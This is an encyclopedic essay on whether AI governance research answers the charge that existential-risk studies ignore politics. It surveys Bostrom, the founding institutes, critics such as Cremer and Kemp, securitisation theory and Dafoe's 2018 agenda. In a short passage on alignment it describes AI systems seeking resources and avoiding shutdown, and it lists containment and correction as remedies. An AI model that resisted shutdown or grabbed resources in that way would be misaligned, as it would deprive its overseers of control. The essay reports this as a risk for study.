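# Does AI Governance Research Answer the Charge That Existential-Risk Work Ignores Politics?

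## Existential-risk research before its turn to governance

Existential-risk research is the academic and philanthropic field that studies how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its long-term prospects. It developed after 2000 around a few small institutes, at first mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and California. Its researchers have worried more about future technologies, above all artificial intelligence, than about asteroids or volcanoes. Critics have long accused the field of treating extinction as a technical matter and overlooking power, the state and democracy. Since about 2017, the same circle of organisations has produced a large body of work on AI governance, the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Whether this newer work answers the accusation depends partly on what the field looked like before and on what the critics mean by politics.

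### What counts as an existential risk

The field's central term, "existential risk", comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which catalogues ways human history could end. Bostrom was a philosopher at Yale at the time, and only one of the four institutes that later led the field existed. The paper sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global), intensity (whether victims can recover, or are killed or permanently crippled) and probability. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

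A conventional world war, a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan all fall below the threshold for an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover from them. Bostrom still called such events horrible, and noted that a disaster humanity survives may destroy a persecuted people.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of the definition and divided existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate before reaching "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. It may reach maturity in a form that wastes most of the value it could achieve, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but identifying a wasted future requires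 a view of what a good one contains, and Bostrom accepted that the concept is partly evaluative. A permanent world dictatorship can therefore qualify even if it kills no one. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, later criticised the definition because a society that permanently stops developing technology can also qualify.

### The far future and the arithmetic of priority

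Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. The idea predates the name, and Bostrom illustrated it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The case compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger. Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last one per cent would also prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

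The expected-value argument turns this thought into a ranking of actions. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Counting space settlement and minds that run on computers as well raises Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake to 10⁵². He drew from this the "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

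The calculation depends on assuming that the value of lives adds up, so that two are worth twice one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Bostrom stated these assumptions, left the problem of extremely small chances unresolved, and argued that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent extinction, though perhaps less urgent ones. Even if we accept all of this, the calculation only ranks goals and doesn't settle who may pursue them or by what means.

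### Four institutes and their early money

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the money. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. According to MIRI's history, the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, an aim that MIRI's staff now regard as dangerous. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the "Friendly AI" problem of how to build such a system so that it does people good. From 2006 the investor Peter Thiel helped to pay for the institute's public conference, the Singularity Summit.

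Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), an insider who admits to bias, writes that FHI began short of money, with three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff sometimes wrote on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. AI became central only after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the danger of machines far more capable than people.

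According to Sandberg, about 60 per cent of the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which was started with money from James Martin. Another 20 per cent came from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. None of the large early shares came from an AI company, which is relevant to the later complaint that the field depends on money from the industry it warns about. After *Superintelligence*, technology fortunes and the foundation Open Philanthropy became more important sources of funding.

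The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. CSER studied extinction-level threats from technology and came to work on biological engineering, climate and biodiversity as well as AI. In 2014 Tallinn, who would later be an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. FLI has always done more convening, campaigning and grant-making than research. In 2015 it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, circulated an open letter on AI safety and opened a grant programme with $10 million from Elon Musk. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first round.

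People as well as money moved between these institutions. CSER's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, an early policy brief by Beckstead, Bostrom and colleagues, had seven authors from FHI, CSER, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which promotes evidence-based ways of doing good) and other bodies. All seven had an Oxford affiliation. The early field was a small network, so the later objection that a few unrepresentative experts settle questions for everyone has some factual basis, whether or not the experts' conclusions were right.

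### Why technical work came first

Technical AI safety, or alignment research, is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In 2002, Bostrom gave an example of failure in which someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Nobody in the example is malicious, but the makers mistook a means for a final goal when they wrote the instructions, and the machine was powerful enough for the mistake to be fatal.

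Oxford researchers later generalised the example in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a clever system need not be moral. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would have reason to use some of the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, so dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers prevent it. Sandberg lists the remedies that FHI staff explored: sealing a system off from the world, making it accept correction or interruption, and having it learn human values by observing what people do.

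One argument for putting this work first was that if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a careful government that builds one will fail just as a reckless firm would. Another was that the alternatives looked weak. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and he warned that for some inventions a single breach of a ban could be terminal. He instead recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers.

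For years, MIRI's leaders likewise had much more hope in a technical solution, because an enforceable international agreement looked so difficult. According to MIRI (2024), the organization began retreating from alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public outreach and governance research in 2023. Its chief executive said MIRI changed course because it had lost confidence that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than expected.

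Researchers' training and choice of topics also led them away from politics. Sandberg names philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as the disciplines of the researchers FHI brought together. The institute also looked for questions that others neglected, which steers researchers away from subjects with a large political literature. Bostrom, for example, ranked nuclear war among the gravest dangers but wrote that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on its strategic and political side.

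These are respectable reasons for a division of labour, but they rest on a political assumption. The argument about bans assumes that commercial demand is fixed. A political scientist would ask which firms and ministries create that demand, and whether law or public pressure could weaken it. Bostrom did discuss arms races, and he observed that states may put a technology to military use even where engineers could make it safe. But he treated such rivalry mainly as a reason to expect trouble, and wrote little about how it arises or who profits from it.

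### Three meanings of "politics", and what the field had of each

The charge that existential-risk research ignores politics depends on what "politics" means. It can mean what states and parties do, such as laws, treaties, elections and wars. It can mean power, or who can make others do what, whether through a government, a company or a private fortune. It can also mean the right to decide, or whose consent a choice needs before it binds everyone.

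A treaty capping the size of AI systems would raise questions about states, power and the right to decide. The question about states is whether the United States and China would sign it. The question about power is which countries and firms would keep the strongest systems under the cap, and the answer might be unwelcome even if everyone signed. The question about the right to decide is why a few negotiators and their advisers should be allowed to settle the matter for the rest of the world. A researcher can write at length about states while hardly addressing the right to decide.

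Existential-risk research discussed state action from the start. In 2002, Bostrom argued that no single country can do much about many existential risks, and he called for a framework of international cooperation. He also considered what should happen if cooperation failed. In his example, someone has built a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom, and others could soon use the same technology to make self-replicating devices that destroy the biosphere. He hoped most states would accept regulation and monitoring. He argued that a coalition should press the others to join and, if persuasion failed, use force or the threat of it, because preventing the destruction of humankind overrides the normal ban on violating sovereignty. The force should be no greater than necessary, he added, and the people of the offending country might be due compensation.

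That passage is clearly political, but in it Bostrom barely addresses who has the right to decide. He named no body that would judge whether the danger was real or which coalition had the standing to strike. He treated public support chiefly as a practical requirement, because without it democracies would struggle to act before the danger had shown itself. Elsewhere in the paper, he did want wider public awareness so that people could hold a constructive political debate about countermeasures.

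The same paper includes a one-paragraph scenario about power that now reads like a sketch of a later research programme. A small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and forms a world government, and the future then reflects "only the idiosyncratic values" of the system's owners or designers. When Bostrom discussed steering technology, he conceded in a parenthesis that how much "we" can affect depends on how one defines "we", but he did not define it.

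By 2013 Bostrom had come closer to addressing consent. He argued that someone who wants informed democratic deliberation to determine public policy would also favour reducing existential risk, provided that most of the world's people would support it on reflection, which he thought plausible. His argument depends on what people would conclude, but it includes no procedure for asking them.

The 2013 paper also anticipates an objection that critics later made forcefully. Bostrom warned that speculative talk of catastrophe could be used to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that the net result could be more existential risk. In a note, he suggested keeping the total amount of public worry roughly constant but moving a larger share of it to existential risk, away from smaller dangers such as the occasional terrorist attack. This remedy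 does not include courts, parliaments or other checks on emergency government.

Some people in the field had thought about politics, but the charge is much stronger if it means that nobody had made politics a subject of sustained research. Bostrom recommended moving from national security based on unilateral strength towards an international security system, but left the choice of policies for getting there outside the scope of his paper. A 2013 model of rival teams racing to build AI was a rare piece of formal work on competition. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Sandberg recalls, it became increasingly clear that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate set of problems. A 2017 FHI report suggested that managing existential risk might be the decisive geopolitical challenge of the century. It offered three opportunities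 for action, chosen from more than 100 proposals with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers.

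## The charge of ignoring politics and the reply that governance work answers it

People who say that existential-risk research ignores politics have made at least six different claims, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is that the field studies politics little or not at all. The second is that it treats dangerous technology as arriving by itself and neglects the military and commercial interests that drive it. The third is that the field depends on, and stays close to, the wealthy people, firms and states that create the risk. The fourth is that talk of extinction gives governments grounds for surveillance, secrecy and rule by emergency powers. The fifth is that a small, unrepresentative group of experts settles questions that belong to the public. The sixth is that speaking for "humanity" hides unequal exposure to risk and the hierarchy among states.

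### Effective altruism and systemic change

The complaint was first about charity. Members of the effective altruism movement try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or time. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped start the movement around 2009, and it shares many donors, staff and ideas with existential-risk research. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan (2015) objected that the movement neglects systemic change, meaning change to the institutions that keep people poor or powerless.

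MacAskill's marginal method estimates what one more person or one more pound would add while everyone else carries on as before. He used it to help an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become an MP. From that rate and the resources an MP controls, he estimated the expected value of her trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone would do the same calculation for an anti-capitalist revolutionary. The value of a radically different society and the chance that one more activist would bring it about are both unknown, so the method is most useful where institutions stay as they are.

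She saw the same bias in the movement's interest in extinction. Much of the talk at its 2015 conference, which Google hosted, was about existential risk, and the favoured remedy was more money for AI research, a flattering conclusion for people who work in technology. Effective altruism, she wrote, "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". But she conceded that nothing in principle ties it to the status quo, since a movement committed to whatever does the most good might support a revolution.

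In *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, one reply argued that a member should work to change a system if the value of the changed system, multiplied by the member's own chance of bringing it about, exceeds the value of the next best option. The writer thought that many members had considered causes such as trade and debt and rejected them, usually because progress looked hard or plenty of people already worked on them. The writer considered existential risk at least as important and far more neglected. The writer also denied that members had talked themselves into caring about AI, since the movement's founders began with poverty and hardly any had a background in computing.

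The same writer admitted that members were more likely to be biased towards the political status quo than against it, and that V × P might mislead when change requires many people to act at once. Suppose a reform worth a million units of good succeeds only if a thousand people work for it, while each of them could do ten units alone. Someone who assumes that the others won't join finds P close to zero and chooses the ten units. If all thousand reason this way, they produce ten thousand units and miss the million. The formula can handle this case, but only if a movement that advises thousands of people calculates P for the group.

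Syme's general version of the objection, in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, is that effective altruists overlook evidence about how whole societies work and therefore choose the wrong interventions. Syme argues as a socialist, but someone who replied pointed out that some free-market economists make a similar complaint, so the objection doesn't depend on left-wing politics. Much of the disagreement is about which account of society researchers should use, and the objection doesn't settle that.

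Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, extended the complaint to longtermism and rejected Srinivasan's concession. Defenders often reply that effective altruists could in principle evaluate social movements or use sociological methods. Crary argues that their moral method prevents this, because nobody comparing outcomes from a detached standpoint can recognise an injustice that makes sense only in light of a particular group's history. Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, all of which fit within existing economic arrangements, and they rank AI and engineered pathogens as more urgent.

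Crary also states the objection about interests at length. She argues that longtermist foundations shape public life with little accountability, partly with money that tax exemptions have taken from public funds, and that they attract rich backers because they don't examine where the wealth came from. The financial ties are real. MacAskill advised the charitable fund of the crypto exchange FTX, and the fund committed $14 million to his main organisation before FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Crary's explanation of the field's success is harder to establish, because donors may also give because they find the arguments convincing. Her claim about method applies only to work that adds up well-being, and even a historian funded by a longtermist foundation can explain why governments subsidise chip factories without doing that.

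### Cremer and Kemp on causes, emergencies and democracy

The most detailed version of the charge came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Cremer, writing from FHI, and Kemp, writing from CSER. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's founding and still most influential outlook. It combines transhumanism (the belief that moving beyond the present human form has value), total utilitarianism (the belief that the right action maximises total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. They accept that not every author holds all three beliefs, and present the approach as a simplified model of what the best-known texts share.

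Cremer and Kemp's objection about causes begins with technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows a fixed path whatever societies decide. Bostrom, for example, conjectured that unless technological development stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Other writers reason that military and economic competition selects for any technology that brings a large strategic advantage. Many effective altruists think only that trying to stop a technology is a poor use of time. Cremer and Kemp argue that all three views lead researchers to give up on bans and moratoriums and turn to differential technological development.

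History offers some evidence against technological determinism. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. In the early industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were many desperate workers. These cases suggest that a treaty can restrain a technology and that the most efficient technology doesn't always win. A ban on advanced AI still might not hold, because AI promises private firms profits that weather modification never did.

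Researchers on biological risk are often willing to stop or delay dangerous work, but Cremer and Kemp say in a footnote that they found little such willingness among those who wrote about AI. They suggest that the difference may reflect what researchers want rather than what is feasible, because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and risky virus experiments aren't.

Cremer and Kemp argue that determinism also narrows the analysis of risk. Specialists in disasters and climate change distinguish a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and from response risk, the harm that trying to reduce a risk may cause. Most existential-risk texts list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The particles alone would not threaten civilisation, but if a war or a solar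 flare disabled the spraying system for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive abruptly. This danger comes from society's dependence on the system, so a list of hazards would probably omit it.

Of the risks created by responding to a threat, they worry most about emergency powers. They use "stomp reflex" to mean the tendency of governments to use emergency powers in a crisis to reassert their authority and shield it from view. Greater fear makes stronger powers easier to justify, and few fears are greater than that of extinction. Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 11 attacks and which underpins much of its surveillance today. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. The causation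 may partly run the other way, since a government that is losing control has more reason to use special powers.

Nuclear weapons are their best case, because governments have already had to respond to that existential threat. Officials used the danger of sudden war to justify giving the American president sole power to order a launch, an arrangement that the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". They also used it to justify unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military and did not clearly slow the spread of the weapons. This history shows that fear of annihilation can change how a democracy works for decades. It is weaker evidence about the influence of researchers, because the government that gained these powers had built the weapons itself. A closer parallel would be a government that adopted exceptional powers because scholars of extinction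 had recommended them.

Cremer and Kemp give examples of such recommendations, citing Bostrom's 2002 discussion of pre-emptive force and his later case for worldwide surveillance. They add that the organisations able to run a global surveillance system, such as militaries, technology giants and powerful states, are often the ones that create the hazards.

To support their objection about interests, they point to funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, some of it unrelated to extinction. It had also given FHI more than $14 million and spent $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. That last grant weakens any claim that governance work answers this objection, since the new institute studied politics with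 money from the same donors. In the republished version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) wrote that the dominant approach aligns with the interests of "elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

For the objection about who decides, Cremer and Kemp borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce and that has power to make decisions. The field's small network easily meets the first condition, and its outlook is rare even among philosophers. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of them identified with consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results. The second condition is less obvious, since scholars only write papers, but Cremer and Kemp reply that these scholars have sought influence and gained it. A report by the UN secretary-general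 took up their ideas, the British prime minister Boris Johnson referred to Ord, and a dedicated think tank carries their advice to the British government.

Cremer and Kemp propose putting policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies, in which ordinary citizens study and debate a question, and then waiting for wider public approval. They argue that a choice about the future of the species belongs to its members, and that democratic procedures would also lead to better decisions. Models by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggest that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a like-minded group whose members are individually better problem-solvers. Ordinary people might also veto extreme measures that follow from an abstract theory, because they would suffer the consequences. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens' assemblies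 on climate have called for far-reaching action.

The comparison with famine is limited because hungry voters can see what is wrong, whereas an extinction risk may give no warning. Cremer and Kemp also mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, and they take these complaints as a sign that citizens do care about risk. Someone who thinks those fears are misplaced could instead conclude that the public often worries about the wrong things.

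### Securitisation and the meaning of "humanity"

Securitisation means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed the theory in the 1990s. In their account, a speaker claims that a danger threatens the existence of something valuable, such as the nation, and that this permits steps that normal rules forbid. When an official calls migration a security threat, for example, the label itself makes it easier to bypass parliament or the courts.

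In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that national security is the wrong framework for dangers to human survival and could even make them worse. He proposed "existential security" instead, which makes humankind the object that policy protects. He later studied why great powers so often fail to combat such dangers. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on national-security arguments about AI, summarises that work as showing that treating a danger as a threat to all humanity tends to favour collaboration and mutual restraint, while treating it as a national threat tends to prevent them. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applied the framework to nuclear weapons.

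Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed Sears's attempt to define a term that the field had used loosely. But they doubted that security politics would become benign if it protected humanity instead of the nation. Someone has to decide who speaks for humanity, most likely the states and experts that already have power. The result could be the pursuit of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also pointed out that people have often defined humanity so as to exclude others, for example by classing some peoples as savages and part of nature. Treating everyone as one endangered species also hides large differences in how much risk people face and how much they create.

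They also worry about the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat, such as an army at the border, is direct and urgent, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm one day, so there is always more of it to reduce. If governments respond to risks with the methods they use against threats, exceptional measures may spread and never end. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that governments manage AI as a risk instead of identifying it as a threat. That advice avoids the problem only if risk management stays within ordinary policymaking, as the article also urges.

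Hobson and Corry describe a danger but do not show that existential-risk research has caused it. Dropping the word "humanity" would not clearly help, because a government that speaks only for its own nation gives outsiders even less standing. Their argument is strongest as a demand that anyone who proposes to protect humanity explain which governments would act and who would lose out.

Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, connects the single image of humanity with the objection about causes. He borrows Freud's idea of a screen memory, a recollection that conceals a more disturbing one by standing in for it. He argues that images of human extinction evoke the ecological destruction already happening, especially the climate crisis, but obscure the capitalist conditions behind it. Such an interpretation is hard to test, because a text could count as repression whether or not it mentions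 climate change. A reader can at least check whether a text names the people and institutions that cause the danger. Davidson also attributes to Bostrom and Ord an estimate that human extinction has a one-in-six chance of happening in the next century. The estimate is Ord's, and it covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including those that people survive. Cremer and Kemp had already noticed the same mistake in the press.

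### The case for the field

Defenders can now answer the broad charge that existential-risk work ignores politics by listing publications. *The Era of Global Risk*, a collection of essays by researchers in the field, has chapters on the governance of science, global justice and military AI, and another on ecological breakdown by Kemp himself. The literature on AI governance since 2017 is much larger.

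Governance work doesn't answer a narrower charge, that the field neglects relevant scholarship. The field could produce a great deal of research on treaties and regulation and still neglect it. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, complain that the field pays almost no attention to existing research on extinction and genocide. In the journal database JSTOR they found 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide", but only a little over a hundred for "existential risk". These counts alone can't show that the neglected studies would have been useful. But Hobson, who works at CSER, and Corry also found little engagement with sociology, social theory or critical studies of security.

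Defenders also have a good argument that not everyone needs to study politics. An engineer who makes reactors less likely to melt down doesn't have to settle who should own power stations, and alignment is likewise a problem for whoever builds a powerful AI system. When thousands of people studied politics and very few studied alignment, one more researcher would probably have contributed more by working on alignment. This is the marginal reasoning that Srinivasan criticised, but it works better for research than for revolution, because a few people can advance a technical subject without waiting for everyone else. The argument holds only if somebody studies the political half of the problem and the technical researchers don't assume political conclusions, such as that a ban is impossible. Before 2017 the field did poorly on both counts.

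Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the complaint about representation applies to most academic disciplines. Nobody expects marine biologists to match the world's population in age, income or religion. A defender can even call the imbalance useful, because people study what matters most to them, and those who care unusually strongly about the far future study extinction. This defence is reasonable as long as a group's conclusions don't bind anyone else. Researchers in any field who recommended permanent surveillance of private homes would face questions about their right to decide.

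Concern about extinction also doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives. If an event has a one per cent chance of killing all roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, which would justify a large effort to prevent it on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp agree that many theories of value give reasons to prevent extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born.

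They dispute only the further claim that most of what matters lies in the far future. That disagreement can change which policies look acceptable. Someone who counts only living people will weigh 80 million expected deaths against the harm a preventive measure does to them, while someone who also counts 10⁵² possible lives may accept almost any such harm.

### How effective altruists received the paper

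The paper's reception became part of the dispute about interests. Cremer (2021) announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that the authors had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. According to Cremer, some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important donors. She did not know whether the fear was justified, but thought it unhealthy for any field. She called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and giving members more control over grants.

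Several funders replied warmly. MacAskill said he was sorry about the authors' experience and offered to help pay for in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Others wrote that such a paper would not count against its authors, and that whoever had predicted retaliation did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want to punish critics, but critics still depended on them. A critic who accepted MacAskill's offer would rely on money from someone whose ideas they were criticizing, and one participant in the discussion stayed anonymous for fear of losing any chance of a job or grant.

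The most substantial criticism in the early replies came from a user named Rubi, who thought the paper covered too much and often asserted problems without arguing for them. Rubi was surprised that the authors still called the case for differential technological development unclear after consulting so many reviewers, and noted that they never discuss how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The authors answered that they had meant to list open questions and weak evidence, and that nobody held the field's standard texts to such a high bar. Rubi replied that pointing out false assumptions is a way of arguing against a view, and that the authors should at least have addressed the most obvious counterarguments.

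Rubi's point about future generations is serious. If people not yet born count, a vote among the living leaves out nearly everyone the decision will affect, so a longtermist can also appeal to democracy. Cremer and Kemp could respond that the unborn can't correct anyone who claims to speak for them, which makes that claim a convenient source of power. Neither side has a procedure that solves the problem, though living citizens in an assembly can at least object when someone misrepresents them.

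Rubi then argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them. Another participant in the discussion objected that this would give donors the dictatorial role the paper had warned about. Several people pointed out that funders do have to choose between good and bad research. But in a small field with few donors, it is hard for anyone to tell whether a donor is judging the quality of the research or dislikes its conclusion.

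### What more governance research could change

People who reply that governance work answers the critics treat the charge as a complaint about which topics the existential-risk field studies. Only the objection that the field leaves out politics is mainly about topics, and the other objections need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it | Possible effect of more governance research |
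|---|---|---|
| Omission | Sustained research on states, law and power | Can refute it |
| Causes | Research on why firms and militaries build dangerous technology, and on how to stop them | Can weaken it if researchers study those motives |
| Interests | Independent funding, or work that goes against the funders' interests | Little by itself; can make it worse if the same donors gain influence |
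| Emergency powers | Proposals with legal limits, outside oversight and an end date | Can make it worse, because more proposals mean more response risk |
| Who decides | Procedures that give the public a real say | Can weaken it or make it worse, depending on who gains influence |
| A single humanity | Analysis of which people and states would gain or lose | Can weaken it or make it worse, depending on whom the proposals favour |

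The number of publications matters less than their content. Someone could write hundreds of pages about export controls and still treat the race to build AI as inevitable, which would not answer the objection about causes. A proposal that seems to go against its funders' interests may also be weak evidence of independence. For example, a cap on the size of AI systems would restrict the largest companies but might also protect them from new rivals.

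When existential-risk researchers had little influence, they could fairly reply that they were scholars, not decision-makers. That reply becomes less convincing when their students work in ministries and their proposals become law. Researchers who studied only the mathematics of AI systems would also have had little reason to recommend surveillance or inspections. Once they design policies, they have to answer for how governments might abuse those policies.

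Critics can consistently complain that the field neglects politics and that it has too much political influence, because people can advise a government for years without studying how governments misuse their powers. The same piece of work can also weaken one objection to the field while supporting another. Bostrom's 2002 discussion of pre-emptive force is about relations between states, which counts against the broad charge that the field ignores politics, but Cremer and Kemp also use it as some of their evidence for the objection about emergency powers.

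## The Oxford research agenda of 2018 and the organisations that followed

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war at Yale, made the fullest early attempt to study politics as part of existential-risk research. In 2016 he began working with Bostrom at FHI in Oxford, where he helped build a small group on AI and politics. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) listed the questions he thought the new field should answer. He finished a first draft in July 2017 and version 1.0 in August 2018.

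The agenda's 53 pages are mostly questions and references, with few recommendations. It is good evidence of what the field's founders thought worth studying, and in what order.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe illustrated the problem by imagining a leading AI company that expects a breakthrough. With a major effort, it could reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in areas such as lie detection, cyber operations, persuasion or strategy. Nobody knows which ability will come first, how hard it will be to make the system safe, or which plan for using it would be good for the world. AI governance means preparing for such a situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

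He then listed four sources of catastrophe, starting with "robust totalitarianism". Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders, so that even democracies might slide into dictatorship. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described one way this could happen. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, and autonomous weapons with their own chain of command would remove that protection. He thought the AI of the time would be enough to build such weapons.

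Another source of risk is war between great powers. Nuclear states rely on hidden submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. If AI could locate most of them from satellite images and undersea sensors, a state might be tempted to attack first, or might fear that its rival would. AI could also speed up a crisis until leaders lost control of it.

The agenda also covers the field's traditional worry, that superhuman systems whose goals don't match human values could cause extinction. Dafoe thought this was much more likely if companies and countries were racing to build them, because safety work takes time and money.

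The last source of catastrophe is "value erosion", in which competitors repeatedly give up things they care about to keep up. When Dafoe returned to the idea in 2020, a reader objected that competition often improves safety, since car makers and sellers of baby products advertise how safe their products are. The reader saw the real problem as harm to third parties, who have no say in the purchase. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. He added that each competitor's effort reduces the others' chances, so together they put more into winning than is good for them. His reply explains why competition can be wasteful, but not which values would disappear or how quickly.

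Only one of the four is the failure of technical control that had dominated earlier work. Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions might be close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four, and that without those institutions only a technical miracle might be enough. After the agenda, critics could no longer accurately say that existential-risk research did not study politics at all, though they could still ask how much weight politics received.

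### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel, studying AI politics is like working out the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and studying ideal governance is like looking for the best master plan. The technical part fills about nineteen pages, the politics about fourteen and ideal governance about four.

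The technical questions matter for politics because they affect how drastic a government's measures might need to be. Dafoe proposed studying a "safety production function", which is how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, time, talent or computing power. On an optimistic view, preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system. On a middle view it adds 10 to 100 per cent. On a pessimistic view it adds more than 100 per cent, and the task is like landing on the moon without a test launch.

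If making AI safe requires little sacrifice, ordinary commercial incentives and regulation may be enough. If it requires a lot, and a small lead brings great wealth or power, the problem "may require more extreme solutions". Technical estimates therefore matter politically, because a government could cite a pessimistic one as grounds for exceptional powers. Critics who worry about emergency powers would want to know who makes the estimate and who can challenge it.

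Under AI politics, Dafoe covered domestic politics, the international economy and security. He said that whether a government is liberal and democratic depends partly on who controls wealth and on the technologies available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. The last two could help citizens. For example, voters who like a small party but don't want to waste their votes could promise to support it only if 40 per cent of the electorate did the same.

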